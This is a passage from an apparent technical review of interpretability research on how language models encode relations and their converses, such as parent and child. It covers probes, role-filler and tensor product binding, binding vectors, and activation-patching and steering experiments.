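Kim and colleagues say they have not examined large pretrained models, and they doubt that such models encode all their knowledge with a single geometry. No one seems to have published a replication of their experiments in a pretrained model, but two studies test parts of the idea.

In *Relation Geometry in Semantic Space of Language Models*, Cao, Yamada and colleagues (2026) fitted bilinear probes to pairs of nouns in three pretrained models. The probes classified each pair as one of six relations, including hypernym and hyponym, or as unrelated. Each pair of word senses appeared in only one order, so the fit did not force the matrices for converse relations to be transposes of each other. The test words did not appear in the training data.

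They then swapped the words in each test pair and counted how often the probe gave both the right relation for the original order and its converse for the swapped order. With the best model, Llama 3.1 8B, the probe did so for 25 per cent of both hypernyms and hyponyms, or 18 and 17 per cent after they subtracted the score of a probe trained on random vectors. For parts and wholes, the figure was only 7 per cent.

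If the matrices for converse relations were transposes of each other, and the other matrices were symmetric, every pair that the probe labelled correctly in one order would also be labelled correctly in the other. The 25 per cent should then match the probe's ordinary success rate, but its F1 scores were 0.49 for hypernyms and 0.46 for hyponyms. F1 is not quite the share of correct answers, but the gap suggests that the probe often failed to transfer between directions. This is only weak evidence against a shared matrix for parenthood, because word meanings may work differently from facts about people. The main results also come from each model's final layer, whereas the bilinear structure in the family-tree models was strongest in the middle layers.

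Detkov and Thomson (2026), in *Do World Models Learn Global Understanding?*, studied parenthood itself but did not fit probes. They fine-tuned pretrained models with 270 million to 4 billion parameters on the family relations of 512 people from Wikidata, whom they renamed. The models failed to infer missing parent and child facts from their converses. They did better on "successor" and "predecessor", where each person has at most one of each. Average accuracy on missing facts for these two relations was 45 per cent with sentences that skipped the person in the middle, such as "Dana's parent's parent is Vera".

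Another experiment suggests that large families are part of the problem. Detkov and Thomson trained a small transformer from scratch on a tree of 1,024 people and varied the chance that a parent has a second child. As in the sentence about Vera, the model had to predict the end of a two-step path without seeing the person in the middle.

| Chance of a second child | Accuracy on missing parent and child facts |
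|---|---|
| 0 | 99% |
| 0.1 | 63% |
| 0.2 | 35% |
| 0.5 | 13% |
| 0.75 or more | 3% or less |

In the two sample families of Kim and colleagues, each couple also has two children, but the separate words "son" and "daughter" give every question a single answer. This may be one reason why some of their models succeeded. The encoding does not require single answers, because a bilinear score can rate any number of children highly. Repeating the experiments with "parent" and "child", in families of different sizes, would show whether the models still learn a shared matrix when a question can have several answers.

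## Roles and fillers: storing who stands where

A matrix for "husband" or "mother" links one person to another. A model could instead record each person's position, with Alice in the parent role and Beth in the child role. This is the vector counterpart of positionalism, the view that parenthood has two positions and no separate converse. The people are the fillers of the roles, and the model would represent a fact as a sum with one term for each filler in its role.

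### One matrix for each role

The plain sum of two entity vectors loses their order, but a model can preserve it by transforming each vector differently before adding them. Wattenberg and Viégas write the simplest version as

r = Ax + By

where x and y are the two entities and A and B are different fixed matrices. If A stands for the parent role and B for the child role, the code for "Alice is the parent of Beth" is A·Alice + B·Beth. Swapping the names gives A·Beth + B·Alice, which is generally a different vector.

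Suppose v is the feature "doctor". The inner product of r with Av measures whether the parent is a doctor, and the inner product with Bv measures whether the child is. If A and B are random orthogonal matrices, Av and Bv are nearly orthogonal, so the two readings barely interfere. But the activation has to hold twice as many directions, which increases the error, and longer lists of entities increase it further. Attention heads do something similar when they multiply the vector at one position by a fixed matrix and add the result at another. The comparison is not exact, because a head's matrix has low rank and different heads need not write in nearly orthogonal directions.

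In this scheme, each concept has a separate direction for each role. Wattenberg and Viégas call these duplicates "echo features". A sparse autoencoder would tend to find 2m features for m concepts, and a researcher who did not know A and B might think Av and Bv were unrelated.

Duplicates also complicate steering. To remove "doctor" from the whole representation, a researcher has to subtract both directions:

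r − c₁Av − c₂Bv

Later layers may respond more strongly to one direction than to the other, so finding the best c₁ and c₂ takes experiments on the model's output. But separate directions make it possible to change the parent's profession without changing the child's, which a single "doctor" direction would not allow.

Wattenberg and Viégas left open whether real networks have such duplicates. Zhang and McCoy later trained sparse autoencoders on sentences such as "the actor will see the chef" and matched each feature to the word and role it fitted best, such as "doctor as subject". Depending on the model, the feature was more active on a sentence with that combination than on one without it in 73 to 98 per cent of comparisons. This suggests that many features are specific to a role, but it does not show that every noun has one feature per role.

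### Tensor products

Paul Smolensky's tensor product representation, from the late 1980s, gives the roles vectors too. It binds a filler f to a role r by taking their outer product, frᵀ, and adds up the results:

E = f₁r₁ᵀ + f₂r₂ᵀ + …

Reading a filler back out is called unbinding. It uses a vector uⱼ whose inner product is 1 with role j and 0 with every other role. Multiplying E by uⱼ removes all the terms except the one for role j, which leaves

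Euⱼ = fⱼ

Such vectors exist whenever the role vectors are linearly independent, even if they are not at right angles.

For example, choose these vectors:

- Alice (2, 1) and Beth (1, 3)
- Parent role (1, 0) and child role (1, 1)

The unbinding vectors are then (1, −1) for the parent and (0, 1) for the child. The code for "Alice is the parent of Beth" is the matrix E with rows (3, 1) and (4, 3). Multiplying it by (1, −1) gives (2, 1), which is Alice, and multiplying it by (0, 1) gives (1, 3), which is Beth. If Beth is the parent instead, the rows are (3, 2) and (4, 1), and the same unbinding vectors return Beth as the parent and Alice as the child.

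"Beth is the child of Alice" also puts Alice in the parent role and Beth in the child role, so the sum has the same two terms and the sentence is encoded as the same matrix E. This encoding passes the read-out test, where the fixed operation is swapping the two unbinding vectors. It also passes the edit test if the model answers both questions from E. Replacing Alice with Carol in the parent role then changes the answer to "Who is Beth's parent?" from Alice to Carol and makes Beth the answer to "Who is Carol's child?"

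All this assumes that the roles are "parent" and "child". A model might instead use the grammatical roles "subject" and "object", with the relation as a third filler. The first sentence would have Alice as subject, "parent of" as relation and Beth as object. The second would have Beth as subject, "child of" as relation and Alice as object. These two codes have no term in common. A fixed matrix could exchange the subject and object roles, but the model would still have to map "parent of" to "child of".

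A tensor product can also take up a lot of space, since binding two vectors of length N takes N² numbers. *Optimal quadratic binding for relational reasoning in vector symbolic neural architectures* (Hiratani and Sompolinsky, 2022) compares it with schemes that compress the result. One of these, the holographic reduced representation, takes only N numbers, but compression adds noise. On a scale where guessing zero for every coordinate has an error of 1, recovering one member of a single bound pair has an error of about 0.5 with the holographic method and 0.2 with the best method in the paper. Adding more pairs to the sum causes more interference. A model that needs only a few roles can keep the tensor product much smaller by using short role vectors. With fillers of length 128 and roles of length 4, for example, E has only 512 entries.

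### Is this still a linear representation?

The activation h of a language model is a vector, so researchers flatten E into a vector and add a linear map W and a bias b:

h = W vec(E) + b

Each role vector combines with W into a single matrix that acts on the filler. For parenthood, this gives

h = A·Alice + B·Beth + b

which is the additive form again, apart from the bias. For a short list of unrelated roles, the two proposals are therefore equivalent. The tensor product adds something when roles resemble each other, as "adjective of the subject" and "adjective of the object" do. McCoy, Soulos and colleagues (2026), in *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks*, point out that all the major binding schemes of this kind are special cases of a tensor product followed by a linear map. A good fit therefore does not show which of them a model uses.

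The formula is consistent with the linear representation hypothesis in that the activation is still a sum of directions, one for each filler in its role. A linear probe can also recover the filler of either role. Zhang and McCoy construct such a probe from a fitted tensor product. They undo W with a pseudo-inverse, multiply by the unbinding vector for the role, and compare the result with the vector of every possible filler. Each step is linear, so one matrix and a bias can perform all three.

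Under this formula, Alice has a different direction for each role, so an activation is not an unordered set of independent concepts. The directions are also related to each other. For 10,000 people and two roles, 10,000 filler vectors, two role vectors and one shared map generate all 20,000 directions. If all features were atomic, a model would have to learn "Alice as parent" and "Alice as child" separately.

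Swapping the roles is not a change of sign either. The original code minus the swapped one is

(Alice − Beth)(r_parent − r_child)ᵀ

which depends on the two people. No single steering vector can therefore reverse the relation for every pair.

### Fitting roles to simple sentences

Zhang and McCoy tested the hypothesis on sentences of the form "the [subject] will [verb] the [object]", with 77 occupations and five verbs. They fitted the filler vectors, the role vectors, W and b to reproduce a model's activations, then tested the fit on new sentences. They used three embedding models, which turn a text into one vector, and three language models with 8 to 20 billion parameters. For the language models, they took the final-layer activation at the full stop, by which point the model has processed the whole sentence.

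The fitted codes explained 90 to 94 per cent of the variance in the embedding models and 64 to 74 per cent in the language models. Probes built from these codes mostly worked about as well as probes trained directly on the activations. For the embedding model ModernBERT, the built probe identified 90 per cent of subjects and 92 per cent of objects, compared with 99 and 96 per cent for the trained probes. For EmbeddingGemma, both kinds of probe scored nearly 100 per cent.

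The codes also predict analogies between sentences. If "lawyer" replaces "doctor" as the subject, every other term cancels and the activation should change by

W vec((lawyer − doctor) r_subjectᵀ)

whatever the verb and object are. In ModernBERT, the changes produced by the same substitution in different sentences had an average cosine similarity of 0.89, and their similarity to the predicted change was 0.94. Zhang and McCoy also used the predicted changes to solve analogies, ranking all the sentences as possible answers, including the one they started from. This avoids a problem that Linzen found in tests of word analogies. The predicted changes worked at least as well as differences between actual activations.

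These results show that the activations split fairly well into separate contributions from the subject, the verb and the object, but not that the contributions of "actor as subject" and "actor as object" have anything in common. The 82 different words have filler vectors with 128 or 256 dimensions, so these vectors can all be linearly independent, and W can then send the two uses of "actor" to any two directions. Atomic features would produce the same fit and the same analogies.

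A better test is to withhold some combinations of noun and role during fitting. Zhang and McCoy left out all sentences with any of seven nouns as the subject or any of seven others as the object. "Professor", for example, appeared only as an object. If the direction for "professor" as subject were unrelated to the one for "professor" as object, the fitted code could not predict it. The codes explained an average of 95 per cent of the variance in sentences with the missing combinations, against 97 per cent in other new sentences. This is good evidence that the embedding models represent a noun in related ways in both roles, although the score also reflects the familiar words in each sentence. Zhang and McCoy did not run this test on the language models.

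McCoy and colleagues ran a similar test on seven language models, using word lists and two-clause sentences. They trained a separate network to reconstruct the text from the activation at the full stop, then replaced that activation with the fitted code. If the fitted code were useless for the withheld combinations, the network could at best fill the empty positions with the leftover words in a random order. With n leftover words, it would be right once in n! attempts, or once in six for three words. With the fitted codes, the network did substantially better than this for all seven models.

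This result can be reconciled with Wang and Sun's proposal that transformers represent an entity differently as a subject and as an object. Their proposal concerns facts learned in training, whereas the sentences here are in the prompt. A model could use related vectors for "Alice" whether she is the subject or the object of a sentence in the prompt, and still fail to connect what it learned about her from separate training documents.

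### Which roles does the model use?

In "the actor will see the chef", the actor is the grammatical subject, the first noun and the person who sees. Zhang and McCoy fitted their codes only to active sentences with this template, so their results cannot distinguish these three roles or show whether converse wordings share a code. In the passive sentence "the chef will be seen by the actor", the actor is still the person who sees, but the chef is the subject and the first noun. If the roles were "the one who sees" and "the one who is seen", both sentences would have the same fillers in the same roles. If they were grammatical roles or word positions, the actor and the chef would swap roles.

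McCoy and colleagues used more varied sentences, including passives. They compared grammatical roles with word positions counted from both ends of the sentence. At the full stop, word positions gave clearly better reconstructions in all seven models, even when they trained the reconstructing network to produce a grammatical analysis instead of the original sentence.

If word order is the main structure in these activations, "Alice is the parent of Beth" and "Beth is the child of Alice" should have different codes at the full stop. But the experiment does not test this directly. McCoy and colleagues did not try roles based on meaning, such as "the one who hires", and both of the network's tasks require the exact wording. A network trained to answer "Who hired whom?" might rely on a different part of the activation.

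For complex sentences in the middle layer of GPT-OSS, the network's reconstruction accuracy was 71 per cent from the real activations and 96 per cent from the fitted codes. McCoy and colleagues suggest that the real activations contain a noisy version of the structure, which the fitted codes make exact. However, they build the codes from the correct words and positions, so the codes can contain information that the activations have lost. They acknowledge that a successful fit does not show that the model represents everything in the codes.

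The roles seem to depend on the task and the part of the model. McCoy and colleagues also gave GPT-OSS six tasks, including turning an active sentence into a passive one. This time they replaced the activations at every layer for all the words that varied between inputs. They treated each activation as a record of its word and all earlier ones. Roles designed for each task, which were grammatical for the three language tasks, worked better than word positions. With these roles, GPT-OSS's accuracy stayed within 2.4 percentage points of normal on every task. Edits that moved a word from one role to another usually changed the output to match.

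Even here, GPT-OSS was given only active sentences to make passive, so the results do not compare the codes of two converse wordings. To compare them, one could fit a code to "Alice is the parent of Beth" and similar sentences, then use it to predict the activations for "Beth is the child of Alice". If the model uses roles based on meaning, the prediction should be better with Alice kept in the parent role. If it uses grammatical roles, the prediction should be better with Beth in the subject role. The prediction would also have to account for the different words in the two sentences.

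### Keeping several facts apart

Suppose the prompt describes both families. If one activation contains both facts, its code is

(Alice + Carol)r_parentᵀ + (Beth + Dan)r_childᵀ

Unbinding the parent role now gives Alice + Carol, and the sum doesn't show which child belongs to which parent. Roles preserve the direction of the relation, but they don't distinguish two instances of it. A model could use more specific roles, such as "parent in the first sentence", or keep the facts in separate activations. It could also give the parent and child in each fact a shared label.

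Feng and Steinhardt (2023), in *How do Language Models Bind Entities in Context?*, found evidence of such labels. They used prompts that pair people with attributes, such as one person who lives in the capital of France and another who lives in the capital of Thailand. They propose that the model adds a binding vector to the activation at each name and a matching one to the activation at each attribute:

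- first name + b₁, and France + c₁
- second name + b₂, and Thailand + c₂

The model answers a question about the first person by retrieving the attribute whose binding vector matches b₁. When Feng and Steinhardt swapped the binding vectors, the models tended to answer as if the two people had swapped attributes.

Wattenberg and Viégas describe this as storing information by reference instead of by value. The vector b₁ has no meaning apart from the match with c₁. A feature-finding algorithm could therefore find a direction that corresponds to nothing in the text, and anyone who examines one activation at a time would miss the relation between two entities.

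For the two families, binding vectors would serve the same purpose as the family numbers in the earlier two-score example. A model could use the label that Alice and Beth share to get from either of them to the other, so it would not need to store the fact twice. But a shared label shows only that two people belong together. To tell who is the parent, the model would also need a role for each person. This problem does not arise in Feng and Steinhardt's example, because a person can live in France but not the reverse.

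In *Monitoring Latent World States in Language Models with Propositional Probes*, Feng, Russell and Steinhardt (2024) turned this idea into a method for reading facts from activations. Given "Greg is a nurse. Laura is a physicist", the method first uses probes to find the names and occupations. It then scores each name-occupation pair with a bilinear form, which is high when the two activations have matching binding information. Greg should score higher with "nurse" than with "physicist", and the method combines the best matches into propositions such as WorksAs(Greg, nurse). The bilinear form depends mainly on a small part of the activation, called the binding subspace. The researchers built the probes from simple templates, but the probes also worked on short stories and Spanish translations.

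Unlike the matrix for "husband" in the family-tree models, this bilinear form measures whether two things belong together, while separate probes identify what kind of thing each one is. Like DistMult on nationalities, the method could do well without representing the relation's direction. A test on "Greg is Laura's father" would need to show that the probes can also identify who is the father and who is the child.

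### Reading the direction of a grammatical link

Links between words in a sentence have a direction, which the types of the words do not always determine. In "Alice hired Beth", both names depend on the verb, one as its subject and the other as its object. Wattenberg and Viégas review work by Hewitt and Manning, who found that distances between word vectors in BERT, an earlier language model, reflect distances in the sentence's grammatical tree. But a distance is the same in both directions, so it cannot show which of two linked words depends on the other.

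Diego-Simón and colleagues (2024) address this with a "polar probe" in *A Polar Coordinate System Represents Syntax in Large Language Models*. The probe uses a matrix P to project the activations of two words into a smaller space and takes the difference:

P(hᵢ − hⱼ)

The length of this vector shows whether the words are grammatically linked, and its direction shows the type of link and which word depends on the other. The polar probe recovered the type and direction of links much better than a probe that used distance alone.

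Exchanging the two words reverses the vector. The polar probe is therefore a fixed-offset model inside a subspace, and it uses the same parameters for a link and its converse, with the sign reversed. Two words that depend on the same verb in the same way would have to share a position in the subspace, much as siblings did.

These links are grammatical, so they do not directly give each person's role in the event. In "Beth was hired by Alice", Beth is the subject, but Alice did the hiring. A probe for who hired whom would have to combine the subject link with the form of the verb. For "parent of" and "child of", a probe would also need the meaning of the noun, since "Alice is the parent of Beth" and "Beth is the child of Alice" have the same grammatical structure with the names swapped.

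## Interventions on roles and on each direction of a query

Two studies from 2026 edited activations to test whether models use roles to answer questions about relations stated in the prompt. In one, adding and subtracting the same vector swapped two people's places in a family. In the other, a vector meant to represent a noun's role made the noun more or less likely as an answer, but did not seem to change who had done what to whom.

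### Recombining activations from two prompts

In *Cognitive Maps in Large Language Models*, Qin, Cohen and Reddy (2026) gave 11 open models short prompts that state two relations among three people, such as "Alice has daughter Beth. Beth has daughter Carol." They then asked about relations that the prompt stated or implied, such as whether Alice is Carol's grandmother. Their 14 settings also include company hierarchies, comparisons of age and height, directions on a map and gene networks. Models with more than about ten billion parameters mostly answered well, even when the names were random three-letter strings.

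The researchers recorded the activations at every layer for the tokens of the two statements. They replaced some of these with activations from another prompt and held the result fixed while the model processed the question. The model could get the facts only from these activations, so its answers show which facts the recombined activations support. Unlike the weight edits to the family-tree models, these edits last for only one run.

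In the first experiment, the other prompt was "Daisy has daughter Eve. Eve has daughter Fiona." Qin and colleagues replaced the activations at the first "Beth" with those at the first "Eve". If a model records parenthood as an atomic feature of the child, Eve's activations should include "has mother Daisy". Instead, the models answered that Eve's mother was Alice. They also treated Carol as Eve's daughter, although the second statement still named Beth as Carol's mother. Asked for the name of Alice's daughter, Gemma 3 27B split its probability between Beth and Eve.

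Qin and colleagues conclude that the model attaches each name to an abstract placeholder, which they call a symbol, and that the relations hold between placeholders. Eve's activations contained her name and the placeholder for the middle of three people. In Alice's family, the middle person is Alice's daughter and Carol's mother, so Eve took on both relations. This result is good evidence against atomic features such as "has mother Alice" for facts stated in a prompt.

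The placeholders are not just token positions. The researchers swapped the positions of Alice's and Beth's activations in two ways, and the answers hardly changed. But a placeholder could still stand for order of mention, such as "the first person named", because that label would move with the activation.

### A vector that exchanges two people

Suppose that the activation at a name is the sum of a vector for the name and a vector for the placeholder. For Alice, who comes first, this gives

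a ≈ name(Alice) + place(first)

Moving someone from first place to last then changes the activation by place(last) − place(first), whoever the person is. To estimate this change, Qin and colleagues used a second prompt with the order of the names reversed, "Fiona has daughter Eve. Eve has daughter Daisy." They subtracted Daisy's activations when she came first from her activations when she came last. Her name cancels, which leaves the role-swap vector

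δ ≈ place(last) − place(first)

They then added δ to Alice's activations and subtracted it from Carol's:

name(Alice) + place(first) + δ ≈ name(Alice) + place(last)

name(Carol) + place(last) − δ ≈ name(Carol) + place(first)

The models answered as if Alice and Carol had swapped places, with Carol as the grandmother. The edit worked in most settings and models. The exceptions included the three spatial settings, such as east and west. The researchers suspect that tokens after the names contain copies of the same information, which the edit didn't change.

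Tensor product binding would not predict this result. It multiplies name vectors by role vectors, so moving Daisy from first to last would change the code by Daisy(r_last − r_first)ᵀ. Because this change contains Daisy's vector, adding it to Alice's activation would not move Alice correctly. Adding the name and role vectors is enough here because each name has its own activation.

The role-swap vector consists of one vector for each layer, and the researchers added all of them at once. It also may not represent a family role. The model reads from left to right, so Alice's activations are the same whether the next words are "has daughter" or "has mother", and they can encode that she comes first but not that she is a mother. In the prompts used to estimate δ, the first person named was always the grandmother, so the experiment doesn't separate order of mention from generation.

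One could test whether δ represents order of mention or generation by taking it from "has daughter" prompts and applying it to "Alice has mother Beth. Beth has mother Carol." If δ represents order of mention, Alice and Carol should still swap roles. If it represents generation, adding it to Alice should not make her the grandmother, because δ turns a grandmother into a granddaughter.

### Separate links between people

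If the placeholders don't contain the relation, the model must store it another way. Qin and colleagues compared two possibilities. The model could store each statement as a separate link and combine the links when it reads the question, or it could give each person a location as it reads the statements, as in the fixed-offset and rotation models. In the second case, Carol's location would depend on every step from Alice to her.

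To test this, the researchers used the prompt "Alice has mother Beth. Beth has daughter Carol", which makes Carol Alice's sister. They took the activations from "has daughter" to the end of "Carol" and put them into the original prompt, in which Carol is Alice's granddaughter. If those activations contained Carol's relation to Alice, the models should then have treated Carol as Alice's sister. They mostly still treated her as the granddaughter, as expected if the activations describe only the link from Beth to Carol.

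This is evidence against a fixed offset as the main encoding of these relations, though there were exceptions, mostly in family trees. When Qin and colleagues transplanted activations in the opposite direction, Gemma 3 27B answered some questions as if Carol had kept her location from the other prompt, and others as if she had not. It also did worse on a question about Beth and Carol, although their relation was the same in both prompts. The activations may therefore contain both links and locations. The researchers don't know why the model relies on links for some questions and locations for others.

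### Giving Beth another mother

Keys determine which positions an attention head reads from, and values are what it reads there. Qin and colleagues propose that a model answers "Who is Beth's mother?" in three steps:

1. It uses Beth's name to find her placeholder. The key contains the name and the value contains the placeholder.
2. It follows the link from Beth's placeholder to her mother's.
3. It uses the mother's placeholder to find her name. The key contains the placeholder and the value contains the name.

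To test whether the models need names in the keys of earlier layers and the values of later ones, the researchers replaced selected keys and values with averages over 100 prompts containing other names. The models still answered well when the original names remained only in the earlier keys and later values, but failed with the opposite arrangement. In Gemma 3 27B, keeping the names in about 200 keys and values, roughly 1 per cent of the total, was enough.

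They then edited only the values that supply Alice's name, replacing them with Daisy's. The model still named Beth as Alice's daughter, but it now named Daisy as Beth's mother.

This edit fails the edit test, because it changed one answer and left the converse answer as it was. One might conclude that the model stores the fact twice, once for each direction. But the two answers could still depend on a single link. Number Alice's placeholder 1 and Beth's 2:

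| Question | Name to placeholder | Link | Placeholder to name |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who is Alice's daughter? | Alice → 1 | 1 → 2 | 2 → Beth |
| Who is Beth's mother? | Beth → 2 | 2 → 1 | 1 → Daisy (edited) |

The edit changed how the model finds a name for placeholder 1, which matters only when Alice is the answer. If a database program stores each family link once, but looks people up in one list and prints their names from another, changing a name in only the second list also produces contradictory answers. The experiment is therefore compatible with the model storing one link or two. The edit test is informative about how a model stores a relation only if the edit changes the relation itself.

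The two explanations make different predictions about other relations. Suppose the prompt also includes "Alice employs Frank". If the edit changes how the model retrieves Alice's name, the model should now name Daisy as Frank's employer too. If the edit changes a separate copy of "Beth's mother is Alice", the model should still name Alice as Frank's employer.

Another edit by Qin and colleagues changed both directions, this time for yes-or-no questions. They replaced the keys that lead from Alice's name to her placeholder with Daisy's keys. Gemma 3 27B then answered "yes" to both "Is Beth's mother Daisy?" and "Is Daisy's daughter Beth?" Each question contains both names, so the model can find both placeholders and check the link without retrieving a name. It still answered yes-or-no questions well when the researchers removed names from all the values. So whether an edit carries over to the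 converse can depend on the form of the question. But this edit also changed a name rather than a link.

Keys and values other than the edited ones can also supply a name. At some stages of the search, either the selected keys and values or the ones left out were enough on their own. This redundancy may explain why similar edits had unexpected effects in some settings, including comparisons of speed. *Mixing Mechanisms* (2025) reports that models retrieve related entities from a prompt through a mixture of three mechanisms, only one of which relies on position. An edit to one mechanism may leave the others intact.

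Qin and colleagues do not report an edit to the link. Their closest experiment moved Carol's activations between prompts, but both prompts contained "Beth has daughter Carol". Replacing all the activations for "has daughter Beth" with those for "has mother Beth" would also not show whether the model stores one copy of the link or two, because it would overwrite both if there were two.

Their search method could be adapted for a better test. A researcher could remove the difference between "has daughter" and "has mother", instead of removing names, and find the few keys and values that must keep that difference for the model to answer "Who is Alice's daughter?" The researcher could then replace only those keys and values with their "has mother" versions and ask "Who is Beth's mother?" If both questions use the same link, the model should stop naming Alice.

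### Agents and patients

*A Bag of Concepts?* (Dawlah, McMillin and colleagues, 2026) studied the roles of agent (who does something) and patient (to whom it is done). Its sentences include actives such as "The doctor treated the lawyer", passives such as "The lawyer was treated by the doctor", and other constructions. Each noun appears in both roles and in both positions, so word order alone does not determine its role. The main experiments used three pairs of nouns: doctor and nurse, teacher and student, and driver and passenger.

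They trained linear probes to identify whether a chosen noun was the agent or the patient. For sentences with the same pair of nouns, probes on the activation at the final token were right 98 to 99 per cent of the time. For a pair that the probe had not seen in training, accuracy fell to 28 per cent, well below the 50 per cent expected from guessing. Probes on the activation at the noun itself transferred somewhat better:

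| Probe | Qwen3.6-27B | Gemma 3 12B | Gemma 3 27B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Final token, same pair | 0.989 | 0.975 | 0.978 |
| Noun, new pair | 0.594 | 0.644 | 0.601 |

The model could have a general code for roles despite the poor transfer at the final token. The activation there has to represent both nouns, and in a tensor product, swapping the roles of two fillers changes the activation in a way that depends on the fillers. A probe trained on doctors and nurses can learn a direction that depends on the difference between those two words, which doesn't help with drivers and passengers. Tensor product binding therefore predicts near-perfect accuracy within a pair and failure on a new one. It does not explain why accuracy fell below chance, which Dawlah and colleagues attribute to how they set up the probes.

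Reading order also limits the probes at the nouns. "The doctor treated the lawyer" and "The doctor was treated by the lawyer" give identical activations at "doctor", because the model has not yet reached the verb. In such sentences, a probe can do no better than chance on the first noun's role. Even if it were always right about the second, its accuracy over both nouns would be about 75 per cent. Scores of 59 to 64 per cent are therefore better than they look, but still well below that limit.

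Dawlah and colleagues mainly wanted to know whether roles are present in the part of the activation most closely tied to words. They approximated each activation with up to 16 directions, each of which makes one word more likely in the output. At the final token, probes identified the role only 57 to 59 per cent of the time from these directions, but 95 to 98 per cent of the time from the rest of the activation. A list of the words that an activation promotes therefore mostly leaves out who did what to whom.

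### Changing the answer without changing the role

Dawlah and colleagues then fitted a role direction for each noun, added it to the activation at that noun, and asked "Who treated someone?" They measured the log-odds of "doctor" against "lawyer" as the answer. In one example, the log-odds without steering averaged 8.56 when the doctor was the agent and −1.69 when the doctor was the patient, a gap of 10.25.

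A vector that only favours the word "doctor" raises both numbers and leaves the gap unchanged. A vector that makes the doctor the agent should shrink the gap, mainly by raising the second number, because the doctor is already the agent in the other sentences. A vector that pushes towards the patient role should also shrink it, by lowering the first number. The researchers used this shrinkage to test whether steering had changed the roles.

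In Gemma 3 12B, pushing towards the agent and patient roles changed the answers, shifting the log-odds by +0.94 and −0.99, compared with −0.01 for a random direction. But the gap hardly changed in any of the models. In Gemma 3 27B, the strongest push made it 0.18 larger, while a control direction, fitted to a noun that wasn't in the sentence, made it 0.22 larger. The role direction therefore had no more effect on roles than the control did.

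This negative result is weak because a check on the strength of the edits failed. Dawlah and colleagues tried to replace one noun with another by exchanging the nouns' components in the activation. This should have raised the new noun's probability by at least 0.05, but it raised it by less than 0.005 in all three models. They acknowledge that the model may not use the role direction to assign roles, or that the edit may have been too weak to affect the roles.

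### Why only one of the vectors worked

Both studies used the instruction-tuned version of Gemma 3 27B, so the choice of model does not explain the different results. The experiments differed in several other ways:

| | Qin and colleagues | Dawlah and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Where they edited | Two names, adding the vector to one and subtracting it from the other | One noun |
| Layers | All | One, about three-quarters of the way through |
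| How they estimated the vector | Difference between the same name in two places | Mainly the gradient of the answer |
| Role and order of mention | Always changed together | Varied independently |
| Result | The two people exchanged places | The answer shifted, but not the roles |

The estimation method may be the most important difference. Dawlah and colleagues' main method calculates how the score for "doctor" minus the score for "lawyer" changes with the activation at the noun. It averages this gradient over sentences with the doctor as agent and sentences with the doctor as patient. The result is the direction that most increases "doctor" as an answer. The procedure does not require this direction to distinguish the two roles, which may explain why it moved both numbers by similar amounts.

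They also subtracted the average activation for patients from the average for agents, which is closer to how Qin and colleagues estimated δ. At the final token, the resulting directions varied too much across sentence samples to meet the researchers' standard for stability.

Dawlah and colleagues edited Gemma 3 27B at only one late layer, 46 of 62, which may also have weakened the effect. The keys and values from earlier layers were unchanged, so the model could still have read the original roles from them. Qin and colleagues found that names in the keys of the first half of the same model's layers were enough for it to find people's placeholders.

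However, the model was still using the noun's activation at layer 46. When Dawlah and colleagues removed the ten most active word directions from it, accuracy on the role question fell from 99 to 74 per cent. Removing ten random directions did almost no damage, and the model could still recall which person matched a professional cue. The choice of layer therefore can't fully explain why steering failed.

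Editing one noun leaves the other noun's role unchanged. In "The lawyer treated the doctor", a successful edit would make the doctor an agent, but the lawyer would still be one. The model might then split its probability between them, as it did between Beth and Eve. This split would still shrink the gap, so it could explain a weak effect but not the lack of any effect.

Finally, δ may have worked because it exchanged the first person mentioned with the last. Dawlah and colleagues averaged over word order, so such an exchange would not count as a success on their measure. If models record the order of mention and compute roles from the wording only when needed, the noun's activation may not contain a general "agent" direction. McCoy and colleagues found that word positions fit activations better than grammatical roles do, which is some evidence for this explanation.

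The best way to decide between these explanations would be to apply Qin and colleagues' edit to Dawlah and colleagues' sentences. If the edit worked, one could restrict it to a single layer or a single noun to see which restriction made it fail.

### Steering the question

An edit can also change which fact a question is about while leaving the facts alone. In *The Geometry of Contextual Relations*, Zhou (2026) gave models lists of facts such as "Alice eats the apple. Bob eats the pear." Zhou measured how the activation at the last token of the prompt changed when the question moved from one fact to another, and averaged this change over many lists. Adding the average change at one layer in new lists of four facts produced the answer from the intended fact in 84 per cent of cases in Qwen2.5-7B, 54 per cent in Gemma 3 4B and 36 per cent in Llama 3.1 8B. Adding random directions almost never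 produced the intended answer.

So a vector at a single layer and position can work if it selects among stored facts instead of rewriting one. The vector selects a fact by its order of mention. When two people shared the first fact, the vector that worked in Qwen corresponded to the order of the facts, not the order of the names.

Zhou also studied questions about each member of a pair, such as "Whom does Alice love?" and "Who loves Bob?" The activation at the end of a question depended on both the fact and the member asked for, so the two questions about the same fact produced different activations. The average activation for each combination of fact and member explained 65 to 82 per cent of the variance in new examples. This measure does not show whether the two activations share a component for the fact, because each combination has its own average.

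Song, Paperno and Gatt (2026), in *Who Is Left of Whom?*, tested models that take images, and the language models inside them, on pairs of questions about spatial relations. One question asks, for example, whether X is to the left or right of Y. The other swaps X and Y without changing the scene, which reverses the correct answer. Two of the language models nearly always answered "left" or "above", so they got 50 per cent of the original questions right but never answered both questions in a pair correctly.

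Song and colleagues also found a direction, at the names of the two objects in the question, that distinguishes the object to be located from the reference object. Disrupting this direction worsened answers that depend on these roles. In most settings, steering along it improved accuracy and made answers to the two versions of a question more consistent. This edit, too, acts on roles in the question. It helps the model use the objects' locations in the right order, but does not show how the model would store "left of" as a link between the objects.

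*Shared relations, specific choices* (2026) reports that the same relation vector, added to Qwen2.5 at the same strength, had opposite effects on the choice of answer in two prompt formats. Researchers testing whether changing a vector's sign gives the converse should therefore ask about the relation and its converse in the same format, then repeat the test in another.
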